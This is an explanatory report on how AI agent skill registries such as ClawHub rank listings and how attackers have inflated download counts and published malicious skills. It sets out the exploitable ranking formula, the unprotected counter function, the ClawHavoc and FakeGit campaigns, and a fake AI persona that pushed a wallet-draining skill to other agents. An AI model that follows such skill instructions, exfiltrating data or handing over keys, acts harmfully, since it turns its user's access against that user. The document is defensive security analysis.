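# Sybil resistance in registries of agent tools and skills

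## How do registries of agent skills rank what they list?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and calling other services. Agents gain new abilities from packages that other people write. Public registries let people and agents search these packages, and often order the results partly by popularity, measured by downloads, installs or stars. Those counts are open to a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many fake identities to gain influence over a system that treats them as separate. A registry is Sybil-resistant if extra fake identities gain an attacker little, or less than the attacker spends on them.

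### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the format to October 2025, when Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic made it an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Each skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, such as when to run a bundled script and with which options. The agent at first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, and loads the full text of one when a task seems to call for it.

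An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024. The agent uses a tool by filling in typed parameters, whereas it uses a skill by following written instructions. An MCP server may run on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

The meaning of "plugin" varies by platform. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, ran only on the provider's servers, could do only what their manifest declared, and had to pass automated and human review before entering the store. Li and colleagues use this design as their baseline and find that its successors dropped most of its protections. ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw, lists plugins beside skills, and a plugin there is a package of code for OpenClaw itself.

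### From publication to execution

In May 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish to ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Automated checks now run before a version goes public, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*. To install a skill, the user or the agent searches the registry, which returns a ranked list. The user or the agent then picks an entry, and an install command copies its files into the agent's workspace, where the next session loads them. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, call the registry's retrieval and ranking "discovery" and the agent's choice among the results "selection". They test the two stages separately to isolate the weaknesses that SKILL.md introduces at each, though an attacker could combine them.

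Downloading a skill means fetching its files, installing it means adding them to an agent, and executing it means the agent acts on them. The meaning of a popularity figure depends on which of these it counts. A registry can log every download on its own servers, but it can count an install only if the user's software reports it. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub's client sends no logs of individual runs, so ClawHub has no count of executions.

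Any harm would happen when a skill runs, and it usually runs with all the access the agent has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill only copies it, so the skill gets no account or permissions of its own. Its text becomes instructions in a session that already has a command line, files, a network connection and often passwords or keys. The skill adds no new privileges, but it can direct those the user gave the agent for other purposes.

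The format's `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent may use without asking, but in at least one major agent every other tool stays callable. Of 6,061 listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 declared anything in this field, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. Across the full sample of 6,309 listings, half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. These figures measure what the skills could do, not whether they were malicious, and the sample deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones.

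How much a skill can access still depends on the product that runs it. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. In both products, the user approves a skill once, and the approval persists.

### The registries and their numbers

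ClawHub stores the skills it lists. Most other registries only link to files in GitHub repositories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) places skills.sh and SkillsDirectory in this second group, and reports 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 86,800 on skills.sh and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory on 9 March 2026. By May, Saha and colleagues reported 64,000 on ClawHub, 91,000 on skills.sh, 36,000 on SkillsDirectory and 288,000 on LobeHub, another registry. ClawHub seems to have more than tripled in about two months, though the two teams may have counted differently. Adding these figures together would count some skills more than once, because many registries list the same repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues had 238,180 distinct skills after removing duplicates from three marketplaces and a search of GitHub.

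Users typically install MCP servers straight from source repositories. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, began as a catalogue of metadata. It recorded where to find each server's package and left ratings and curation to directories built on top of it.

In a curated directory, the operator decides what gets listed, so popularity matters less. The old ChatGPT plugin store worked this way. ClawHub is an open registry with a small curated part, where fake downloads can't gain a package a position. Only the OpenClaw organisation and its members may publish to ClawHub's official channel. In the plugin category for AI models, packages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come first regardless of their download counts.

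Other registries display different signals. ClawHub shows downloads and stars, while skillsmp shows stars, so Pandey and colleagues had to analyse popularity on the two sites separately. Tessl's *github.com/openclaw/clawhub* page gives each skill a review score and a scan result. Listings on skills.sh show an install count next to the GitHub stars of the repository that holds the skill, and the two numbers can differ widely. The skills.sh page for *clawhub-convex* showed 1 install and 9,100 stars four days after the skill first appeared. Those stars belong to the whole ClawHub code repository, so they give almost no information about this skill. Another skills.sh listing, two days old, showed 1 weekly install and 2,000 stars.

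ClawHub counts at most one download of a skill per identity per day. The identity is the user account if the request carries a valid login token, and the internet address otherwise. One machine that fetches a skill a thousand times in a day therefore adds one download, but a thousand machines at different addresses can add a thousand downloads every day.

ClawHub counts installs more strictly than downloads. It counts the distinct logged-in users who have reported installing a skill, and the count does not fall when someone uninstalls it. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *API and trust* let clients sort skills by installs, but in OpenClaw's *API v1* the old install options sort by downloads. There may be good reasons for the change, since the install count omits users who never log in, but it is an odd choice for Sybil resistance because each fake install requires an account, while a fake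 download requires only an address.

### What a fake count can buy

A false number on a listing page can influence readers even if it doesn't change the listing's rank. Someone who follows a link to the page and sees thousands of downloads may take them as a recommendation.

A higher number improves a skill's rank only if the registry's formula uses that number, and the size of the effect depends on how heavily the formula weights it. Often a skill's exact rank matters less than whether the agent sees it at all, since an agent that asks for ten results cannot choose the eleventh. Saha and colleagues therefore define success at discovery as a rank of k or better for a target query, where k is the number of candidates the agent sees.

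The sample response for ClawHub's search interface in OpenClaw's documentation lists each result's relevance score, name, summary, version, date and owner, but not its downloads or stars. If an agent works from this response alone, fake downloads can affect it only by changing which skills the search returns and in what order. An agent that opens the listing page can also be influenced by the download count itself.

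Developers can also use fake identities against rivals. In May 2026 ClawHub by default hid any skill that more than three different users had reported, so four accounts could in principle hide a competitor's skill until a moderator restored it.

### The ClawHub-style score

For their experiments in manipulating search results, Saha and colleagues wrote down a ranking score modelled on ClawHub's. For a skill s and a query q it is

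S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads(s))

S_lex measures how well the words of the query match the words of the listing. S_vec measures how close the two are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The last term measures popularity, and adding 1 inside the logarithm makes it zero for a skill with no downloads. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the usual default in programming languages, the popularity term has the following values.

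| Downloads | Popularity term | Gain over the row above | Gain per added download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.369 | 0.177 | 0.0020 |
| 579 | 0.509 | 0.140 | 0.00029 |
| 20,579 | 0.795 | 0.286 | 0.000014 |
| 336,399 | 1.018 | 0.224 | 0.0000007 |

Saha and colleagues estimated the average of 579 downloads from 3,000 randomly sampled ClawHub skills. A skill with that many downloads gets about 0.51 from its popularity, and another 20,000 downloads add only about 0.29. Doubling that 0.51 would take 336,399 downloads in total.

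Adding n downloads to a skill that already has d raises its score by 0.08 × log(1 + n/(1 + d)), so the gain depends on the ratio of new downloads to old. At large counts, the logarithm dampens the effect of popularity and keeps a skill with a huge following from burying a better match. At small counts, it helps an attacker. A new skill with 300 fake downloads has a popularity term of 0.457, which is 90% of what the average skill gets from 579 downloads. The first few hundred fake downloads add far more to the score than later ones, and they are also the easiest to produce without drawing attention.

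OpenClaw's current documentation supports the form of this formula. It describes relevance as embedding similarity, plus boosts for matching words in a skill's name, plus a small allowance for popularity that is "log-scaled and capped". It doesn't give the coefficient or the level of the cap, so 0.08 is best read as the figure that Saha and colleagues reported in May 2026. Downloads past the cap add nothing, which would reduce the figures in the lower rows of the table. Unless the cap is very low, the first few hundred downloads are as valuable as before.

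The same documentation states that relevance outweighs popularity, and the release notes for ClawHub *0.16.0* (2026) add that results must show some evidence of a match, with trust and popularity used to break ties. In *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, the publisher Zhang describes losing ten of twelve first places overnight in March 2026 and reading the source code to find out why. A change had made search look first for a skill whose short name exactly matched the query. Zhang's skills that matched only through their descriptions scored between 1.7 and 1.9, while one that held first place for "video editing" scored about 3.2. If those scores are on the same scale as the formula from May, a skill with no downloads would need more than ten million to close a gap of 1.3.

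Half a point for popularity makes little difference between a good match and a bad one in ClawHub's ranking, which probably protects against a careless attacker. But attackers write their own listings and can copy an established skill. Short names are unique only within one publisher's account, so two publishers can offer skills under the same name, and nothing in the ranking formula stops a newcomer from using much the same description. The scores for word and meaning matches then come out nearly equal, and half a point for popularity is enough to decide the order.

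Besides searching, clients can sort ClawHub's skills by downloads or stars alone. Taking the logarithm of these counts would not change their order, and an attacker has to beat the leader's full total to reach the top. Lists of recent activity are easier to climb because older activity doesn't count. For plugins, the trending score is downloads plus three times net installs over the last 24 hours. For skills, it is installs over the last seven days. A modest burst of fake activity can change the ranking in a window that short, particularly on a quiet day.

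### The attacker

From here on, the attacker is someone who can do anything an ordinary member of the public can do, many times over. They can open accounts, publish skills and write the full text of their listings. They can send downloads, stars, install reports and complaints from as many accounts and internet addresses as they can afford. They can also watch the results. ClawHub makes this easy because it returns a numerical score with each search result and requires no login, so an attacker can add downloads, search again and see what changed.

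Attackers cannot alter the registry's servers or its ranking code, edit other publishers' skills, change the model inside the agent, or decide what users ask for. Saha and colleagues assume the same limits, but their attacker only rewrites the text of SKILL.md and leaves the download counts alone. An attacker who wants to inflate download counts mainly needs many identities, because ClawHub allows each identity one download of a skill per day.

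## How have attackers faked popularity on agent skill registries?

ClawHub counts at most one download per identity per day, but this limit protects the count only if it applies to every download. In early 2026, security researchers twice raised ClawHub's counts by thousands without fake accounts, by reaching the counter through routes that had no limit. Some criminals instead published hundreds of near-identical skills, others spread malware across thousands of GitHub profiles, and one used a fake AI persona to recommend a scam. Several sources say criminals also faked download counts and ratings, but the first-hand reports contain little evidence of this.

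### A download counter with no checks

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawHub, then named ClawdHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions as Elon Musk would. When an agent ran it, a message on the user's command line said they had just been harmlessly hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

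To make the skill look popular, O'Reilly wrote a script that repeatedly sent the same request to ClawHub. O'Reilly told The Stack that the server had no rate limit and didn't check for repeat downloads, so one person could push the download count past 4,000. Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, report that the skill reached first place in the registry.

Developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the experiment. In *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor*, Lier draws on O'Reilly's Reddit post and puts the number at 16 developers in eight hours. Lier wrote the article with the help of AI and had no part in the experiment, so the figure may not be reliable. If it is right, there were about 250 fake downloads for every real user. That ratio hardly matters to an attacker who can fake downloads for free, and 16 developers' machines may hold many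 passwords and cloud keys.

O'Reilly did not publish a similar skill without inflating its count, so nobody knows how many of these developers would have installed the skill anyway. Musk's name may have attracted some of them. The experiment showed that a stranger could use a short script to put a skill in first place, and that real people then ran it.

Li and colleagues cite Cisco's security team for the claim that the most popular skill on a major marketplace was working malware that stole credentials. That skill appears to be O'Reilly's test skill. If so, the claim is not evidence that a criminal's skill had reached the top of ClawHub by then.

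### A second route to the same counter

By March 2026 ClawHub had added the missing checks. A rate limit blocked any user or internet address that sent too many requests, and deduplication ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user or address within an hour (now a day). Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers got round both checks.

ClawHub runs on Convex, a framework for building the server side of an application. Convex makes each function available over the internet by name unless developers mark it as internal. An ordinary download request went to a function that applied the rate limit and removed repeats before raising the download count. But the code also contained a function called `increment`, which raised the count without checking who was calling or how often. ClawHub's developers had evidently meant it for internal use but had declared it public,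 so anyone could call it directly.

ClawHub applied its rate limit and deduplication to only one route to the download counter. Both worked on every request that reached them, but the fake downloads bypassed that route. ClawHub needed to apply the checks to the counter itself.

Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It contained a function that looked like ordinary usage reporting but sent the user's name and the machine's network name to a Silverfort server. The researchers then requested more than 20,000 downloads through the open function, and within minutes the skill led its category.

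The server recorded about 3,900 executions over six days. They came from more than 50 cities, and some were inside public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

Silverfort, like most of the firms that have investigated agent registries, sells security products and benefits when the danger looks large. Its figure of 3,900 counts executions, and an email and calendar skill may run many times a day on the same machine. If every affected agent had run the skill five times a day for all six days, 130 agents would account for the total. The real number of agents could be much higher or somewhat lower. Each request carried a user name and a network name, so Silverfort could probably have estimated the number of distinct users, but it published only executions and cities. Some of the executions may also have come from other researchers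 testing new skills in isolation.

This test also had no control group. Many people want an Outlook skill, so one without fake downloads would still have found some users. A better test would have been to publish two skills with the same function and equivalent descriptions, inflate the download count of only one, and compare how many distinct machines ran each. The 20,000 fake downloads plausibly led to the 3,900 executions, but without that comparison their effect is unmeasured.

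Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. That score combines relevance with downloads, so this one choice doesn't show how much the fake downloads contributed.

### Hundreds of listings from a dozen accounts

While researchers were testing the counter, criminals were uploading malicious skills to ClawHub. Koi (2026), a security firm, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and judged 341 to be malicious. It traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube utilities and automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" it listed a program to install first, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

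The attackers published each type of skill many times. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 28 versions of one automatic updater from a single account, with names that differ only in a random string at the end. Copies can fill several of the search results an agent looks at, pushing legitimate skills out of view, and when a moderator removes one copy, the others stay up. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one publisher that put the same malicious payload into most of its catalogue to reach as many users as possible before anyone noticed.

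Counts of malicious skills differ widely between audits.

| Audit | What it examined | Skills judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 skills | 341 |
| Antiy, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 skills | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills | 49 |

Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives the largest number, counting packages that had ever appeared, including those ClawHub had already removed. In Koi's two audits, the number of malicious skills more than doubled while their share of the registry fell from 12% to under 8%. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, called only 49 skills, or 2% of its sample, "likely malicious". It judged skills against a general list of security risks for language-model applications, and its sample may have missed the worst days of the campaign.

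Antiy attributes the 1,184 packages it identified to twelve accounts, two of which published 1,067 of them. The campaign therefore needed very few identities. No ClawHub limit stopped one account from publishing 677 malicious packages.

### Did ClawHavoc fake its downloads?

The first-hand reports on ClawHavoc don't support the claim by Li and colleagues that the campaign inflated download counts and ratings so that its skills appeared above legitimate ones. If Li and colleagues are right, the campaign would be the first known criminal use of fake popularity on an agent registry.

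Koi describes misspelled names, professional documentation and hidden payloads, but no fake downloads. Antiy's account of the attackers' tactics focuses on documents of 500 to 700 lines that hid the malicious link under "Prerequisites" or "Setup", and doesn't mention inflated counts. OpenSourceMalware did find that one attacker's account had starred skills from another attacker's account, which would be a very small Sybil attack if one person controlled both. It uses the stars, together with shared download links, as evidence that the accounts were connected, but doesn't suggest that the stars affected rankings.

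*007*, an article by the security firm Mitiga, describes an imagined attack on skills.sh in which bots upvote a skill and fake accounts download it in bulk. Li and colleagues cite Mitiga as evidence of the wider practice of faking counts, saying the firm observed automated accounts mass-downloading malicious skills and posting positive reviews. Mitiga did load a malicious testing skill into Cursor, a coding agent, and showed that the agent would copy an entire project to a public repository. Li and colleagues also list this as an incident in which Mitiga published a skill on skills.sh and inflated its count, but Mitiga's article reports no such step.

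Li and colleagues cite a report by another security firm, AuthMind, for a malicious skill that reached first place in its category during ClawHavoc. A high rank doesn't prove that the count behind it was fake. O'Reilly's test skill also held a first place on ClawHub at about that time, so someone may have confused the two skills.

The download figures give some reason to doubt that the attackers faked downloads, but they don't settle the question. According to OpenSourceMalware, one account's 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads in total, or about 20 each. O'Reilly had added 4,000 to one skill with a simple script, so attackers who were faking downloads could have added far more than 20 per skill, unless they were keeping the numbers low to avoid attention. A skill's name seems to have affected downloads more than the number of copies did. About 30 skills named after ClawHub had over 3,000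 downloads, while about 60 YouTube skills had a little over 400.

A few reported counts are higher. OpenSourceMalware says that some of the account's skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Antiy found 60 packages from another account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. Security firms probably made some of these downloads, since several were collecting ClawHub's skills that week. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one skill that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. None of these totals separates real users from scripts.

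Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives a far larger figure of 247,000 confirmed installations, and also reports $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. It says the attackers used twelve compromised publisher accounts, whereas Antiy says they registered as developers themselves. The download counts in the first-hand reports are far below 247,000, and that figure should not be used to measure the campaign without a source explaining how it was confirmed.

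Li and colleagues also classify a July 2026 campaign of copied skills on skills.sh as ranking manipulation, but the same caution applies. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports more than 1.7 million installs, warns that this is not a count of unique users, and does not say that anyone faked the installs.

### Thousands of profiles with one repository each

The FakeGit operation used far more identities. It publishes GitHub repositories that look like ordinary software projects but contain SmartLoader, a program that installs a password stealer. FakeGit had targeted developers for years before it began to imitate agent tools. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 profiles, so the great majority of profiles held just one, whereas ClawHavoc's accounts averaged almost a hundred packages each. More than 800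 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, and the wave of AI-related repositories peaked in April 2026.

FakeGit got most of its credibility by imitating established projects and developers. One repository copied the name and description of a well-known collection of Claude skills. The original had more than 67,000 stars and the copy had 63, which may still be enough to convince someone who only glances at the page. Another repository belonged to a profile that closely copied an established developer's page, with a name that differed by one character. The highest star count Island gives for a FakeGit repository is 90. Island doesn't say who gave the stars. FakeGit had enough profiles to provide them all, but so few stars could also have come from people who thought the projects were real.

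The repositories then spread to public registries, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market, where Island found more than 600 listings for them. Some registries copied the repository's description, including the malicious download link. A cautious developer who looks up an unfamiliar GitHub project on one of these registries may take the listing as independent confirmation, even though both pages carry the attacker's text. AI assistants also recommended some of the repositories when Island tested them.

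Island could not determine whether the attackers submitted these listings or the registries collected them from GitHub automatically. Stricter requirements for people who submit tools, such as a verified account or a waiting period, would not stop listings that a registry's own software copies from GitHub.

Island also counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories across the whole FakeGit operation, so most of them may have nothing to do with skills or MCP servers. The total leaves out thousands of other repositories that stored the malware among their ordinary files, because GitHub publishes download counts only for files attached to a formal release. Infected machines may have added to the total, since SmartLoader retrieves further components from GitHub, and the attackers could have inflated it too. The total is therefore not an estimate of how many people the malware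 reached, or of how many of them a fake profile persuaded.

### An AI persona that recommends its maker's skill

An attacker can also promote a skill outside the registry without manipulating the registry's numbers. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. According to Mitiga, an agent needed only one install command to start posting there. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes an account called BobVonNeumann that presented itself as an AI agent and recommended a ClawHub skill to other agents.

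The skill, `bob-p2p-beta`, was presented as a marketplace where agents could buy services from one another. An agent following its instructions would store the private keys of its user's cryptocurrency wallet in plain text, buy a token called $BOB, and send its payments through the attacker's servers. The publisher on ClawHub used a different name, 26medias, so anyone who didn't connect the two names would have seen a developer and an independent admirer. Payment records showed that the wallet that created the token had also funded the wallet behind the payment servers.

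The publisher also listed `runware`, a tool for generating images and video. Somalkar and Regalado think it was meant to make the account look respectable before the scam skill appeared, though they also mark it as potentially malicious. An honest-looking product can earn an account goodwill and real downloads, which no check for fake downloads would flag.

Somalkar and Regalado, who work for the security firm Straiker, write that attackers already exploit this route widely. However, they document only one campaign in detail and do not report how many agents read the posts, installed the skill or lost money. There are few signs that the campaign succeeded. The token's total market value was about $2,400, and the payment server that was still running offered no services. The case shows that someone tried to persuade agents through a fake peer, but not whether many agents were persuaded.

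### Why a counter flaw and a Sybil attack need different repairs

O'Reilly and Silverfort each exploited a programming mistake that ordinary code changes can fix. The registry has to apply its rate limit and its check for repeats at the point where the count changes, so that no route can bypass them, and block outside callers from the counting function.

A Sybil attack works even when the registry's code has no bugs. Each fake download is made in the normal way, from an account or address that has not yet downloaded the skill that day, so under the registry's rules it should count. The registry can respond only by making identities harder to obtain or by relying less on the download count.

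The length of the deduplication window affects how many addresses an attacker needs. Under the hourly rule of March 2026, one address could add up to 24 downloads a day, so faking 20,000 downloads in a day through the normal route would have taken about 834 addresses. Under the present daily rule, it would take 20,000 addresses, or 2,000 addresses for ten days. This makes faking downloads on that scale much harder, but a few hundred are enough to help a new skill, and 30 addresses can produce 300 in ten days.

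Some flaws fall between the two types. Lier lists "spoofable IPs" among the faults that O'Reilly's experiment exposed. If a server accepts whatever internet address a request claims to come from, one machine can pose as thousands, and a check for repeated addresses no longer hinders the attacker. This attack uses fake identities, but it can still be fixed in code by having the server determine the address itself.

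Registries need other measures to control publishing. Either a cap on new listings per account or a search for near-duplicates would have caught most of ClawHavoc. The cap would have done little against FakeGit, which used one repository per profile. To catch FakeGit, a registry would have to look for features the repositories shared, such as the structure of their malicious ZIP files. According to Island, that structure stayed the same across the campaign while the file names changed.

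None of the first-hand reports on these campaigns documents criminals using many fake accounts to raise a skill's download count. The criminals may not have needed to, since misspelled names and plausible documentation were already bringing in victims. Or they may have done it without anyone outside the registry noticing. A ClawHub listing shows only total downloads, and the registry's operators hold the request records that could reveal a thousand downloads from one rented network.

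## What do fake stars and downloads achieve on older software registries?

Code registries and marketplaces for editor extensions had fake stars and downloads years before agent registries opened, and researchers have measured the effects there more carefully. Fake popularity is common and cheap, but it is less clear whether it brings real users. Two randomised experiments found no detectable gain, yet a developer lost about $500,000 to a fake extension that ranked above the real one and probably had an inflated download count.

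A fake count can sway the people who see it (a display effect) or raise the listing in search results (a rank effect). The difference between these effects may explain part of this conflict.

### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or to show approval. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and some users trade them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called StarScout. In public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, StarScout flagged 6.0 million of 326 million stars as probably fake.

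About 1.06 million of the flagged stars came from accounts that had starred a single repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. A real newcomer who tried GitHub once and gave up would look the same, so StarScout ignores such stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them.

Another 4.93 million stars came from accounts that acted in lockstep. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Some of these accounts had been active for years and had published code, so they looked real when examined individually. But a merchant who reuses accounts and promises quick delivery has to star the same repositories with many of them at about the same time.

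Fake accounts also star famous projects, probably to look normal, so a few flagged stars don't show that a project's owner bought any. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where more than 10% of all stars were flagged and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 flagged stars and they made up most of that month's stars. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

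Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers tested StarScout in two indirect ways. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that another team had already documented. They also checked how many of the repositories and accounts it flagged had disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories had, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and under 4%. The account figures are more direct evidence of fake stars, because GitHub removes malware repositories whether or not anyone bought stars for them.

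Because of its threshold of 50, StarScout also misses small purchases. The FakeGit repositories that imitated agent tools had at most 90 stars each, so StarScout would probably have missed most of them.

Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were mainly disguised malware. In a random sample of the surviving repositories, 31% were spam or phishing. The rest included AI projects, tutorials, blockchain projects and ordinary tools, whose owners may have wanted to impress users or investors. Fake starring surged in 2024. That July, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign behind it.

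Few of these repositories reached a wide audience. He et al. found only 78 of the 18,617 on GitHub's Trending page, though the archive they used covers just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to published packages, 738 in all, and no other package in the same registry depended on 70% of those. This is a poor result for someone hoping to build a successful project, but it matters less to someone distributing a fake game cheat, who only needs people to download the file once.

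To estimate the promotional effect of fake stars, He and colleagues modelled how the number of real stars a repository gained each month depended on the real and fake stars it had gained earlier. In the version that compares each repository with itself over time, a doubling of fake stars was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. A doubling of real stars was associated with about 29% more the next month. Fake stars gained more than two months earlier were associated with slightly fewer real stars.

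These are correlations, as the researchers stress. A project that buys stars in the month it launches an advertising campaign would show a short-lived rise even if the stars did nothing. The model also counts any fake stars that StarScout missed as real, which could produce the same pattern.

The model is least informative about the repositories that matter most for security, because about 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, too briefly to leave much trace in monthly data. A boost that fades after two months is a bad investment for a start-up, but it would last longer than most of these malware repositories stay active.

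### Download pumping on npm

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Whenever a publisher releases a new version of a package there, automated systems fetch it. Some are mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, and others are scanners that look for malware. npm counts their downloads along with everyone else's. An attacker can therefore raise the count by publishing many harmless versions, a technique that the security firm Tenable calls "download pumping".

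Tenable's *Download pumping* describes the package `ambar-src`, which contained ordinary utility code at first. Its publishers released 428 harmless versions in two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they added malware. They eventually released 724 versions and reached about 50,000 downloads, or roughly 70 per version. The long list of releases also made the package look well maintained.

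Tenable reproduced the effect with three test packages. The one in which only the version number changed got about 136 downloads per version. One with a script that runs on installation got 142, and one whose installation script changed each time got 158. Tenable had expected scanners to download the packages with scripts more often, because attackers often hide malware in installation scripts. With only one package of each type, the differences could be chance, but if they are real, a package gains downloads by looking suspicious.

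An attacker can also fake npm downloads by requesting a package's file over and over. Tenable added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour with an office laptop. Earlier, in 2021, the developer Andy Richardson produced nearly a million in a week for a package that nobody used.

A check for repeated requests would stop someone from inflating downloads with one laptop, but not by releasing many versions, because mirrors and scanners are separate systems that fetch each version independently. ClawHub's daily limit per identity happens to curb both methods, since a hundred scanners add at most a hundred downloads a day, no matter how many versions the publisher releases. But a new skill could still get its valuable first hundred downloads entirely from mirrors and scanners.

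The `ambar-src` case is good evidence that attackers care about download counts. Tenable doesn't report how many developers installed the package, so the case doesn't show whether the 50,000 downloads persuaded anyone.

### The fake Solidity extension

Open VSX is a public registry of extensions for code editors such as Cursor. In June 2025 a blockchain developer in Russia asked the security firm Kaspersky (2025) for help after losing about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The developer had installed the operating system only days earlier, had added only well-known applications and was wary of online threats. *Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*, Kaspersky's technical account on Securelist, traces the theft to an extension for Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts.

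The attackers had copied the description of a real Solidity extension, but their version had none of its functions and only downloaded malware. When the developer searched for "solidity", the fake ranked fourth and the real extension eighth. The fake showed 54,000 downloads, which Securelist thinks was inflated, compared with 61,000 for the real one. The developer chose the first result with a substantial number of downloads. When the fake didn't colour the code as promised, the developer assumed this was a bug and kept working.

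Securelist attributes the fake extension's high rank to recency, because the attackers had updated it on 15 June and the real one had last changed on 30 May. Fake downloads were probably not the main reason, since the fake had fewer downloads than the extension it beat. A GitHub discussion of the registry's code supports the recency explanation. The formula quoted there adds separate terms for rating, downloads and age, and a participant notes that it puts freshness ahead of downloads. An attacker can improve freshness for free by publishing an update.

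The download count may still have helped by adding to the fake's search score and by making the listing look established to a developer who had passed over the three results above it. The theft therefore involved both the fake's search rank and its displayed download count, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

Open VSX removed the fake extension on 2 July. A day later the attackers published another with the real extension's exact name and nearly the same publisher name, with a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l". It soon showed about two million downloads, more than thirty times the real extension's total, but still ranked one place below the real one in Cursor's search results. Either the ranking gave little weight to downloads or something else lowered the fake's position. The order may also depend on where someone searches. In *Add sorting by "relevance" to extension browser*,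 a Cursor user complains that extensions with many downloads crowd out better matches in the editor, and asks for the relevance order that the Open VSX website uses.

Koi attributes the theft to a group it calls WhiteCobra and has published parts of a plan that it says the group wrote. Under the plan, members would run a script until an extension reached 50,000 downloads, to give developers "social proof". They would also use thousands of residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections, so that the downloads seemed to come from different people. This is a planned Sybil attack on a download counter, and the first-hand reports on agent registries contain nothing similar.

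The same plan includes advertising on X, where bots would promote the extension and posts would claim that more than 50,000 developers had switched to it. The fake number was meant to persuade people who had not yet opened the registry. A later extension from the group showed 108,000 downloads, against 64,000 for the real one. Koi says the inflated count led many victims to trust the extension, including a security professional with ten years' experience. The plan shows that the attackers expected fake downloads to work, but impersonation, advertising and a high search position could each have persuaded the victims.

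The download counts on such listings are a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Koi found more than 2.9 million downloads across a related set of extensions and presumed that most were fake. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said the 35,800 downloads reported for a different campaign overstated the number of affected users. According to its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the total included downloads generated by bots and by the attackers' efforts to gain visibility.

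### Two experiments with fake popularity

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether fake popularity leads to real use. In two experiments, they randomly chose which packages to boost on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, so differences in quality or advertising should average out between the boosted packages and the rest.

In the first experiment, the researchers identified 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They picked 100 at random and asked 20 people they knew to star all of them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 packages in that group. The median repository in the study had no stars beforehand. By 21 May, the median for the 75 packages without bought stars was 20 stars higher than for the untouched packages, and the median for the 25 with bought stars was 69 higher.

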